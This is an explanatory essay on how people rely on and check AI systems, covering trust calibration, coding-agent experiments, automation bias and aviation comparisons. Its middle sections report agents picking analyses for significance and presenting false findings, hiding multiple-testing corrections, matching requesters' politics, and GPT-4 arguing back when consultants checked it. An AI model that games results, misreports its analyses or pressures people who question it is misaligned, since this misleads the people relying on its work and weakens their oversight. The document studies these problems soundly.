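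Participants carried part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If a participant's estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, it was three or four points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished the grammar task believing that the AI was right 90% of the time instead of 60% would therefore begin planning a trip with an estimate 9 to 12 points higher. In Lee and See's terms, her trust would lack specificity, because she would be trusting the system as a whole.

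As participants saw results, they also revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 80% of the time and is as sure of this as if she had already seen ten cases. If the AI is right in five of the next ten, her estimate should fall to 65%. If she revises it only half as far, it will fall to 72.5%, and she will still trust the AI too much.

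This slow response contrasts with the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found. But they measured choices, while Biswas and colleagues tracked numerical estimates of accuracy. A small drop in an estimate may change a choice between two close alternatives.

Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they accepted its output. Biswas and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered after accounting for those beliefs.

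Biswas and colleagues treat resetting trust completely between tasks as the rational response. That is too strict if systems that do well on one task also tend to do well on others, because good grammar checking is then some evidence of good travel planning. How much trust should carry over depends on how well accuracy on one task predicts accuracy on another, which users of a new chatbot seldom know. Fluent writing is a particularly poor guide, since a language model can describe a nonexistent train connection in perfect grammar.

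## Professional analysts working with AI agents

An AI agent can do most of an analysis, including opening the data files, writing and running the code, and drafting the report. In early 2026, 20% of the 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed for Anthropic's *Coding Agents in the Social Sciences* (2026) used coding agents. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. On 27 October 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, published an experiment that tested this assumption.

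### An agent with randomly assigned preferences

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 analysts trained in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme. The analysts worked with Claude Code and had to recommend whether to extend or end the programme. They made four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. One decision, Turner (2026) reports in *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost.

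For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers instructed the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without misrepresenting the data, and to concede if the evidence contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been about 50%, whatever they preferred. For example, if 80% of them would have chosen yield per hectare anyway, they would have matched the coin 80% of the time when it selected that measure and 20% of the time when it selected the other, which averages 50%. The 86% figure means that the coin changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points, so in at least 72% of the decisions, the analyst would have chosen the other option if the coin had landed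 the other way.

Some analysts had stated a view before the agent gave its own. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the experiment, says that they switched in 60% of cases where the agent disagreed with them and in 6% where it agreed. Forming an opinion first therefore only partly protected them from the agent's influence, although analysts who volunteered an opinion may have held it more firmly than the others would have.

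The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, which had a weaker effect. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative, and chance could explain the difference (p = 0.069). But the agent's preferences on the four method decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation mainly through the method, which determined the estimate that analysts compared with the programme's target. The prediction analysis was exploratory, and with 50 people the improvement is only about ten more correct predictions.

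Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Someone reading the explanations would therefore rarely learn that the agent had influenced the choice. The explanations may still have been sincere, since an analyst can believe a good argument and reuse it without crediting its source.

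Experts gave similarly incomplete accounts long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which manipulated asking prices influenced estate agents' house valuations as much as students'. The students admitted the influence, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

### Why an accuracy score would miss the influence

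The farm analysts' choices were neither overreliance nor underreliance, because both options in each decision were defensible. If an examiner gave full marks for any defensible method, an analyst who always followed the agent and one who always ignored it would both score 100%. RAIR and RSR, the two measures of appropriate reliance, can't be calculated unless advice can be classed as right or wrong. The researchers could detect the agent's influence only because they had assigned its preferences at random.

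It is also hard to fault any individual analyst for following the agent. An analyst with no strong preference between two sound methods loses nothing by using either, and one who changes her mind after hearing a good argument is behaving as she should. In ordinary work, a model's tendency to choose one method might also reflect experience recorded in thousands of published studies, and so be some evidence for that method.

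In the experiment, however, the preference came from a coin flip, so it was not evidence for either option. The arguments for it were honest but one-sided, and an equally honest case existed for the other option. If an analyst accepts whichever case she hears, the coin flip determines her recommendation. The cooperative would then receive what looks like an expert's considered judgement but could have gone the other way for reasons nobody examined. This is a loss even if no single step was mistaken, and it is one reason the researchers suggest that agents present the arguments for both options.

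Analysts also appeared to benefit from working with the agent. Another 11 analysts, who chose to work without it, took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used it. Six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. The gap in errors is unlikely to be due to chance, but the analysts chose whether to use the agent, and those who worked without it had less experience on average. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the agent.

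The 86% comes from one task in one field with one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers strengthened the agent's preferences so they could measure the effect, and a model's ordinary preferences might influence people less. Analysts didn't hear the same arguments from a human colleague, so the result can't show whether they deferred more to the agent than they would have to a person.

Anthropic was studying its own product, so an independent replication would be useful. But the main finding is unflattering to Anthropic, and the researchers preregistered the four main comparisons. The comparison of speed and errors, which is the most favourable to the product, has the weakest design.

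### How a defensible method changes the answer

An invented version of the farm problem shows how much can depend on the choice of method. Suppose that farms in the programme raised their yield from 5.0 to 5.6 tonnes per hectare, while other farms went from 4.0 to 4.4. The programme pays for itself if it adds at least 0.4 tonnes per hectare. A difference-in-differences analysis compares how much each group's yield changed. A levels adjustment compares the groups' final yields after allowing for the difference in their starting yields. For that adjustment, suppose that a farm that starts one tonne per hectare ahead of another typically finishes 0.6 tonnes ahead.

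| Method | What it assumes about farms without the advice | Estimated effect (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Both groups would have gained the same amount | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Levels adjustment | Farms with the same starting yield would have finished with the same yield | 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 |

The cooperative should end the programme under the first method and extend it under the second. The yields alone don't show which assumption is true, because nobody observed how the enrolled farms would have done without the advice. An expert might know, for example, whether the better farms were already approaching the highest yield their soil allowed. With four such decisions there are 16 possible analyses, and the final report usually presents one.

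The choice can also depend on something irrelevant to the question, such as the programming language. Nesta, a British innovation charity, asked an AI agent to estimate effects from survey data. The agent reported effects for individuals on every run when it used R, and effects for the population when it used Python. Nesta attributed the difference to the most popular software libraries in each language. Either choice could be right, but an analyst who asked for Python because she knew it better would probably not realise that she had also chosen which effects to estimate.

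In another of Nesta's tests, modelling choices changed the main estimate by up to 100%. In every run, the agent also failed to notice that the data violated core assumptions of the model, a problem Nesta's human analysts had found. A reviewer who treated every difference between the runs as a matter of taste would have missed this shared error.

A model's prior beliefs about a subject may also influence its choice of method. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave agents the same numbers with different descriptions of what they represented. The agents' conclusions leaned towards the models' prior beliefs. One task concerned whether an exposure caused a disease. An agent could adjust for follow-up visits and medication, but these came after the exposure and might be among its effects, so adjusting for them could remove part of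 the effect the agent was supposed to estimate. The paper suggests that the description may have less influence when the user specifies the effect to estimate and points out which measurements came after the exposure.

### Searching until something looks significant

An agent can also run many analyses in a few minutes and report the most striking one. Statisticians commonly call a result significant if its p-value is at most 0.05, meaning that a result at least as strong would occur no more than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. That 5% applies to a single analysis chosen in advance. If an agent runs 20 independent tests on data with no real effects, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

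Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, created about 100 datasets in which nothing had any effect. They told agents that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" and recorded how often each agent reported a significant result.

| Agent | Datasets with a significant result reported |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
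| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

All of these findings were false, but the analyses behind them could be sound. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's programs on new datasets with no effects, the programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as a valid test should. The false findings came from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. A reviewer who checked the code and the statistical method would have found nothing to correct.

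The request pushed the agents towards a striking result, so these percentages would not apply to a neutral request. The agents' behaviour also varied by task. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked for the most statistically compelling result from a well-known study of minimum wages in fast-food restaurants, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to present the smallest of about 30 p-values as its main result and showed no sign of selecting for significance. GPT-6-Luna picked a given measure of employment, or a given set of controls, at least twice as often when that choice produced the most significant result as when it didn't. Two other AI models reviewed GPT-6-Luna's analyses and judged up to 99.5% of them methodologically sound.

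Researchers can measure this selection by running an agent again from the same starting point. In one test, Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna survey data from 46 countries and asked for a compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. It ran six regressions, one for each type of welfare support, and reported the one with the clearest negative result (p = 0.0123).

The researchers then ran the agent on 1,000 random subsets of the countries. In half of the subsets, this analysis looked at least as significant as it had originally, and the agent chose it in 15.8% of them. In the other half, where it looked less significant, the agent chose it in 6.4%. Subsets of the first kind are rare, so the agent would choose the analysis in about 6.5% of all possible subsets. Dividing 15.8% by 6.5% shows that it was about 2.4 times as likely to report the analysis when the result was favourable.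 The corrected p-value is the original multiplied by this ratio:

0.0123 × 2.42 = 0.030.

This finding remained significant. In the simulations with no effects, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to about 5%. But it requires hundreds of extra runs and makes real effects harder to detect. With the correction, one moderate effect was significant in 49.5% of datasets, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen beforehand.

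The agents' own warnings were less useful. Three of the four agents usually calculated a correction for running many tests, but they never applied it to the p-value they returned as the main finding. Depending on the agent, only 7% to 25% of the reports with a significant finding gave the corrected figure in their opening.

### When separate teams use the same model

Readers often trust a finding more when several teams reach it separately. This is reasonable if the teams choose their methods independently. Suppose five teams each choose between two defensible methods, and each team is equally likely to pick either. All five will pick the same method about 6% of the time. If they all use a model that prefers one method, and each team follows that preference 86% of the time, all five will pick the same method 47% of the time. Their agreement would then reflect the model's preference more than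 what they studied.

The farm experiment did not test this, since each analyst's agent used its own coin flips. It shows only that a shared preference, if a model had one, could pass through experts into their reports. The 86% figure is also a high estimate for ordinary use. If each team followed the model 65% of the time, all five would agree about 12% of the time.

The immigration data give stronger evidence that a model favors certain analyses regardless of who asks. Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna 20 times on the full dataset with a request from a supposed pro-immigration think tank, and 13 runs led with the same analysis. When the request came from the anti-immigration side, 11 of 20 runs also led with it. If two opposed think tanks each ran the agent once, both reports would lead with this analysis about 36% of the time. A journalist might find this agreement between political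 opponents unusually convincing, even though both sides had relied on the same model's choice from the same data.

Earlier models seem to have been more responsive to the politics of the request. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave agents pro- and anti-immigration personas and found that their results tended to match their personas. Gunsilius and colleagues found the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Thirteen of 18 anti-immigration agents reported significant negative effects of immigration on support for welfare, and nine of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant positive ones. The pattern disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Newer models may therefore be less likely to tell users what they want to hear. But teams with different politics would then also be less likely to disagree, and disagreement alerts readers that the method matters.

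Other experiments found plenty of variety in AI analysts' work. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises work by Bertran and colleagues in which AI analysts testing one hypothesis on one dataset reached conclusions that varied about as much as those of human teams in similar studies. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with human teams that had worked on the same immigration question. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code's were more varied. But Claude Code tended to put the number of immigrants in a country and the rate of new arrivals into the same main statistical model, which none of the human teams had done.

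Variety between runs does not rule out a shared tendency. Suppose each team's error has two independent parts, one from the model and common to all teams, with a standard deviation of s, and one peculiar to the team, with a standard deviation of e. The average of n teams' estimates then has a standard error of

√(s² + e²/n).

If s is 1 and e is 2, the standard error is 2.2 for one team, 1.4 for four and 1.02 for 100. Adding teams cannot reduce it below 1, however much their results differ. To judge how independent several reports are, a journal or ministry would need to know which model each team used and who chose the method. The explanations in the farm experiment would rarely have provided this information.

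If models steer analysts towards the better of two methods, the literature will improve and results will be easier to compare. But a flaw in a widely shared method does more damage, because fewer teams will have used another method that could expose it.

### What happens when people check the agent

Before AI agents were common, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who worked with or without GPT-4 as a chatbot. On product-development and writing tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher.

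Another task was a business case in which the spreadsheet figures were misleading unless the consultant also used details from interview notes. About 84% of consultants without GPT-4 reached the right recommendation, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. This was overreliance in the usual sense, and checking recommendations against an answer key was enough to detect it. Consultants could not easily tell in advance which kind of task they had, because both looked like normal consulting work.

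Many of the consultants tried to check the answer. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) examines the conversations that more than 70 consultants from the experiment had with GPT-4. When consultants checked facts, pointed out problems or disagreed, GPT-4 often responded with more arguments and data supporting its recommendation. Questioning GPT-4 was therefore a poor way to test its answer, just as asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer is. The study covers one 2023 model and one business case, and it can't show how many consultants would have corrected their answers if GPT-4 had replied more neutrally.

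With an agent, people can also check each action as it happens. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it changes a file or runs a command, but a user can approve all actions in advance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, new users approved everything in advance in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

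Experienced users thus seem to stop approving each action and instead watch for moments when they need to step in. If they were simply becoming complacent, they would interrupt less as their approvals became automatic. But the figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or missed other errors. People interrupt for many reasons, including to add information they forgot. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and users who found the agent unreliable may have given up before they became experienced. Nearly half of the agent activity in Anthropic's data from its public programming interface was software engineering, where a failed test often exposes a mistake, but no test will fail because an agent made a defensible but arbitrary choice of method.

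It is also hard to tell from usage records who made a decision. Anthropic's *Agentic Coding and Persistent Returns to Expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. The farm analysts might well have divided decisions with their agent in the same way. An analyst who heard the agent's case for yield per hectare and then told it to use that measure appeared in the record to have made the decision herself.

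Supervision also takes up a growing share of people's time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions at Anthropic in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Agents there spend about 80% of session time waiting for a person. Someone with several agents waiting has a strong reason to approve the next step quickly, and a suggested method that comes with a good argument is among the easiest things to approve.

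## How far the autopilot comparison applies to written analysis

An analyst who approves an AI agent's work step by step has much in common with a pilot supervising an autopilot. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, defends the comparison and draws four warnings from aviation. People are bad at monitoring machines that rarely fail, struggle to take over at short notice, lose skills they stop using, and accept the machine's output too readily. How well these warnings apply to a written report depends on the conditions in which people check the machine's work, which varied widely across the seven cases.

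| Case | More accurate alone | How often the machine fails | Independent evidence | Time a check takes | When the truth comes out | Does the machine argue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with a cockpit monitor | The monitor, slightly (88% to 84%) | 12% of events, by design | Gauges and a map | Seconds | At once, from the gauges | No |
| Flight 447 | The autopilot in normal cruise; only the crew after it disconnected | Rarely | Other instruments, but no angle-of-attack display | Seconds | Within minutes | No |
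| Collision warnings (TCAS) | TCAS | Unknown; many advisories prove unnecessary | Little beyond the view from the window | Longer than pilots can spare | Within a minute | No |
| Chest X-rays | The AI, compared with 78% of radiologists | Varies by condition | The X-ray and the patient's history | Minutes | Often never for certain | No, it gives a probability |
| Bail decisions | The algorithm, compared with about 90% of judges | No simple rate, because it predicts risks | A written report and a short hearing | Minutes | After months, or never if the defendant is jailed | No |
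| Puzzles with a chatbot | About equal (50% to 46%) | Half the time, by design | The user's own arithmetic | Seconds or minutes | Seldom, without feedback | Yes |
| Farm analysis with an agent | Unknown | No error rate for defensible choices | The data, but no answer key | About 90 minutes to redo the work | Perhaps never | Yes |

In all seven cases, people could have checked the machine's output against other evidence. The cases differ most in how quickly people could have found a mistake that way. A student who doubted the cockpit monitor only had to look at a gauge, while an analyst who doubts a paragraph may have to find a contract or rerun a statistical model.

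Slow feedback also makes a machine's record misleading. If nobody discovers its mistakes, a machine that is wrong 10% of the time looks as accurate as one that is never wrong. Only the chatbots and agents gave reasons for their answers, so unlike a warning light, they can explain away conflicting evidence.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Seven cases are too few to show whether adding a person generally helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

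Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The pooled g was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average combinations of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. For example, if the better one averages 80 points alone, with a standard deviation of 10, a g of −0.23 means the combination averages 77.7. Combinations did better on average than the person alone, with a g of 0.64.

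When the person was better alone than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
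| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. This fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the combinations, because chance tends to inflate the higher of two measured averages. If the person and the AI are equally good and each average has a standard error of two points, the higher average will overstate their true ability by about 1.1 points on average. An organisation may also not know in advance which of the two is better. Results varied so much between experiments that the pooled figure is a poor prediction for any particular task.

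The kind of task mattered too. When participants chose between fixed options, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When participants created something, such as a text or an image, combinations did slightly better (+0.19). That gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines ideas, which people may supply, with routine filling-in, which AI does well. A supplier assessment involves both choosing and writing, so working with AI might improve its text but make its verdict on the delivery date less accurate than the AI's own.

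Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

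Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This supports dividing the work, but the comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for making many comparisons. Explanations, which had made no significant difference in 2024, were now associated with larger gains over the person working alone. As in the chatbot experiments, explanations may only have made people agree more often with an AI that was usually right.

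*AutoAnalysis* is itself largely a machine-generated analysis. AI agents found the papers, judged whether to include them and extracted the numbers. An AI from a different company checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. Even so, up to about 10% of all the papers could contain errors, and the two AIs may overlook the same mistakes. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. The results are somewhat reassuring because they are similar to those from 2024, which did not come from this automated process.

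### Does knowing about AI help?

Pilots train on the aircraft they fly, while many people who use AI know little about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether knowledge of AI affects how much people rely on it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After each initial answer, participants usually received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

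People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a move from algorithm aversion to automation bias, and then to more balanced reliance.

Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, so these rates alone cannot show overreliance. A more useful measure is the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, this share rose with knowledge and experience of AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%. This does not show that teaching people about AI would help, because people who already know more may differ in other ways. Only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence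 about real experts.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. After adjusting for practice scores and other differences, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. In practice, the cadets had scored 77% and the public 52%, which is barely better than guessing between two answers, so following advice was often reasonable for the public.

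Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. This result is less secure because the number of trials they analysed is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so the figures probably include trials in which people kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. The cadets' military training may explain why they followed wrong advice less often, but the study did not test this.

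### Why rare errors are easy to miss

The strongest argument for the autopilot comparison is that people will probably check a machine less carefully if they seldom find mistakes, whether it produces steering commands or paragraphs. This argument does not depend on how an autopilot works.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review reporting that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, such as reading an electrocardiogram. This weakens the objection that analysts have no second task, such as steering with a joystick, competing for their attention. Another objection is that classic monitoring experiments used brief signals, while a report stays on the page until the reader has finished.

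Research on visual search answers the second objection. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that airport screeners and radiologists also examine images that stay in view until they choose to move on. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when a target was present in 50% of trials, and 30% when one was present in 1% of trials. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

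The effect may have several causes. People who nearly always answer "nothing there" may get into the habit of answering too soon. Their minds may also wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) linked mind wandering to missed targets in an experiment with 60 people. People also become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), rarer targets led to more misses but fewer false alarms.

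A more accurate machine can still leave fewer undetected errors in total. At Wolfe's rates, people checking 1,000 items would miss 35 of 500 errors when half the items were wrong, and three of ten when 1% were wrong. But each check becomes less useful as errors become rarer. The ten-minute check of a supplier assessment was worthwhile at error rates above 2.1% if it found 80% of errors. If it found only 60% because errors were rare, the break-even rate would rise to 2.8%.

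Adding reviewers does not always reduce the number of missed errors. In the labelling experiment, combining more people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not when each person missed more than half of the targets. In that situation, a majority vote misses more than one person would. If five people each independently miss 60% of errors, the majority will miss 68%. If one objection were enough to prompt a closer look, the group would miss only 8%, but it would also raise more false alarms.

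These percentages come from visual tasks and do not apply directly to reading. A screener knows roughly what a weapon looks like, while a reader may be looking for a wrong date, an invented source or a missing fact. Even so, the effect gives reason to doubt that people will read the hundredth report from a nearly faultless machine as carefully as the first.

### How a language model differs from an autopilot

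An autopilot has a narrow job, and regulators approve it before airlines use it. It behaves much the same from one flight to the next. A language model will attempt almost any written task, and its behaviour can change with the version, the wording of the request or the subject. Good results on one task are therefore weaker evidence about the next than they would be for an autopilot.

In tests by Gunsilius and colleagues using minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no clear sign of choosing analyses for their statistical significance. It mentioned the well-known paper the data came from in 18.7% of its runs, but recognising the paper does not seem to explain this result, which held when the researchers disguised the data's origin. Yet the same model often reported false findings when asked for something compelling. Switching to another agent can also change the method. *AI Coding Agents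 in Social Science* found that Codex and Claude Code measured variables and estimated effects differently when answering the same question.

People may misread the uneven abilities of language models. Earlier experiments cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people judged a system less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. That judgement is sensible for an autopilot that cannot hold level flight, but a language model that miscounts the words in a paragraph may still summarise a contract correctly.

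The flight 447 autopilot also disconnected when its measurements became unreliable, whereas a language model can produce a false statement in the same confident prose as a true one. A misleading analysis may not even contain an identifiable error. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* notes that an analysis can use standard methods and reproducible code but still be unusual among the analyses someone could reasonably have reported.

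Aviation software can also fail without an alert, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. *The Autopilot Problem* (Draeger, 2023) describes a failure that more closely resembles a wrong figure in a report. In January 2023, two Alaska Airlines aircraft scraped their tails on the runway within six minutes of each other. The software that calculated their take-off weights had produced figures 20,000 to 30,000 pounds too low. Draeger speculates that the crews missed the error because the figures were normally right and the crews had never calculated the weights by hand.

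The take-off software is a better model for written analysis than the autopilot. It gave the crews a plausible but wrong answer, and they needed some idea of the right one to notice the mistake. The consequences appeared within minutes, and the airline's director of operations stopped its flights nationwide, but a wrong paragraph may have no visible consequences for years.

### Which findings from aviation carry over

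| Finding from aviation | Evidence from language models | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| People follow wrong instructions despite available evidence | People who consulted a chatbot followed about 80% of its wrong puzzle answers | Yes |
| People miss problems that the machine does not flag | People planning events overlooked a step missing from the AI's plan | Probably |
| General warnings do little to help people find errors | Disclaimers made people follow less advice but mostly choose it no better | Yes |
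| People monitor a consistently reliable machine less closely | Experienced users approved more actions in advance but interrupted more often | Unclear |
| Unused skills fade | The colonoscopy study suggests a decline, but with a different kind of AI | Not established |
| A sudden handover leaves too little time to understand the problem | Analysts can usually stop and reread | Mostly no |
| A rule to obey the machine can be safer than individual judgement | Analysts seldom need to coordinate within seconds | Rarely |

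Of the problems seen with autopilot, mistakes in accepting or rejecting advice have reappeared most clearly in written analysis, partly because short experiments can measure them. Skill loss and declining attention take longer to study. They are rated "unclear" and "not established" because evidence is lacking, which does not mean that analysts are safe from them.

The handover problem may also occur in written analysis, though more slowly. An analyst who has to defend an agent's work to a client may find she doesn't understand it well enough to answer questions. She can ask for another day, but like Bainbridge's plant operators, she needs knowledge she would have gained by doing the work herself.

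Language models can also argue against contrary evidence, a problem with little precedent in the cockpit. GPT-4 did this when consultants challenged its business recommendation. Such arguments can encourage what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, in which people know about contrary evidence but follow the machine anyway. They distinguish this from weak automation bias, in which people do not look at the evidence. Skitka attributed the students' errors mainly to the weak kind.

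### What a less accurate checker can add

An analyst's own opinion is usually a poor reason to overrule a machine that is more accurate than she is, as the example of the 200 supplier assessments showed. But she may still find evidence that the machine is wrong. Suppose it is right on 95 of 100 yes-or-no claims. If she looks up every claim, corrects four of the five errors and wrongly changes one correct answer, accuracy rises to 98%.

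An analyst checking a machine's claims has to catch errors without rejecting many correct claims. When the machine is right 95% of the time, an analyst who finds 80% of its errors will still lower accuracy if she rejects more than about 4% of its correct claims. In Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment, people who opened a source rejected 18% of right answers and accepted 63% of wrong ones. At those rates, their final accuracy with this machine would be only about 80%. They would probably reject fewer answers from a machine that was usually right, but they would also find fewer errors to correct.

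Recent experiments show that a person who is less accurate than an AI can improve or worsen its results. In the 2026 kidney and skin trials, doctors with AI did worse than the AI alone, mostly because they rejected correct advice. In another 2026 experiment, the quiz teams did better than the more accurate of their two AIs. A reviewer's expertise therefore isn't enough to justify human review. The reviewer also needs information the AI lacks or a reliable way to test its claims.

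Asking whether the machine is better makes little sense for some decisions, such as the farm analysts' choices between defensible methods. A person could contribute to such decisions by knowing the farms or by explaining what the cooperative wanted from the programme.

People may also want a human to decide for reasons other than accuracy. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* accepts that machines may be better at some predictions and diagnoses, but argues that a person should remain in charge and accountable. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people making high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise their own judgement, and that they neglect it if they defer to a machine despite contrary evidence. Both arguments concern responsibility, and a person can be fully accountable for a decision that the machine would have made better.

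## Procedures an analyst can borrow

Pilots, airport screeners and intelligence officers use procedures that an analyst could copy, but researchers have tested few of them on analysts. The experiments with consultants and farm analysts mostly measured the problem. One also tested a possible remedy, a briefing on how to use GPT-4, but it did not help. In the misleading business case, about 60% of consultants who had the briefing reached the right recommendation, compared with about 70% of those who used GPT-4 without it.

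| Procedure | Home field | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record an answer before seeing the machine's | Experiments on decision aids | Lay users; weak evidence from analysts | A few minutes per question |
| Check against a source the machine did not use | Cockpit instruments | Call screeners; analogy for written reports | Time, and access to the source |
| Fix in advance what the machine may decide | Collision warnings, air defence | Simulated data analyses; otherwise analogy | Rules that fit some cases badly |
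| Assign a second person to challenge | Two-pilot crews | Analogy alone, and the results are discouraging | A second salary |
| Plant errors | Airport screening | Analogy alone | Preparation and the reviewer's time |
| Audit random claims | Quality control | Arithmetic that applies to any report | Many checks that find nothing |
| Work regularly without the tool | Manual flying | Analogy with pilots and doctors | Slower work |
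| Log the machine's contribution | Flight recorders | Analysts' accounts show the need, not the benefit | Record-keeping |
| Report mistakes without blame | Aviation | Analogy alone | Staff to read the reports |

### Recording an answer first

Cognitive forcing, such as making people decide before they see a machine's answer, reduced overreliance among lay users. The evidence from analysts is weaker, since farm analysts who had already stated a view still switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed.

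A recorded answer also shows where the analyst and the machine disagree, and so where to check. In the example of 200 supplier assessments, the machine was wrong in 20, and 15 of those errors fell among the 60 disagreements. If checking an assessment takes ten minutes and catches an error 80% of the time, checking only the disagreements finds 12 errors in 600 minutes, while checking all 200 assessments finds 16 in 2,000 minutes.

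At five minutes each, first answers add 1,000 minutes, so finding each error takes 133 minutes, slightly more than the 125 minutes it takes when the analyst checks everything. With ten-minute checks, the procedure reduces the time per error only if a first answer takes less than four and a half minutes. It is much more useful when checks are long. If each check took an hour, finding an error would take 383 minutes with first answers and 750 if the analyst checked everything.

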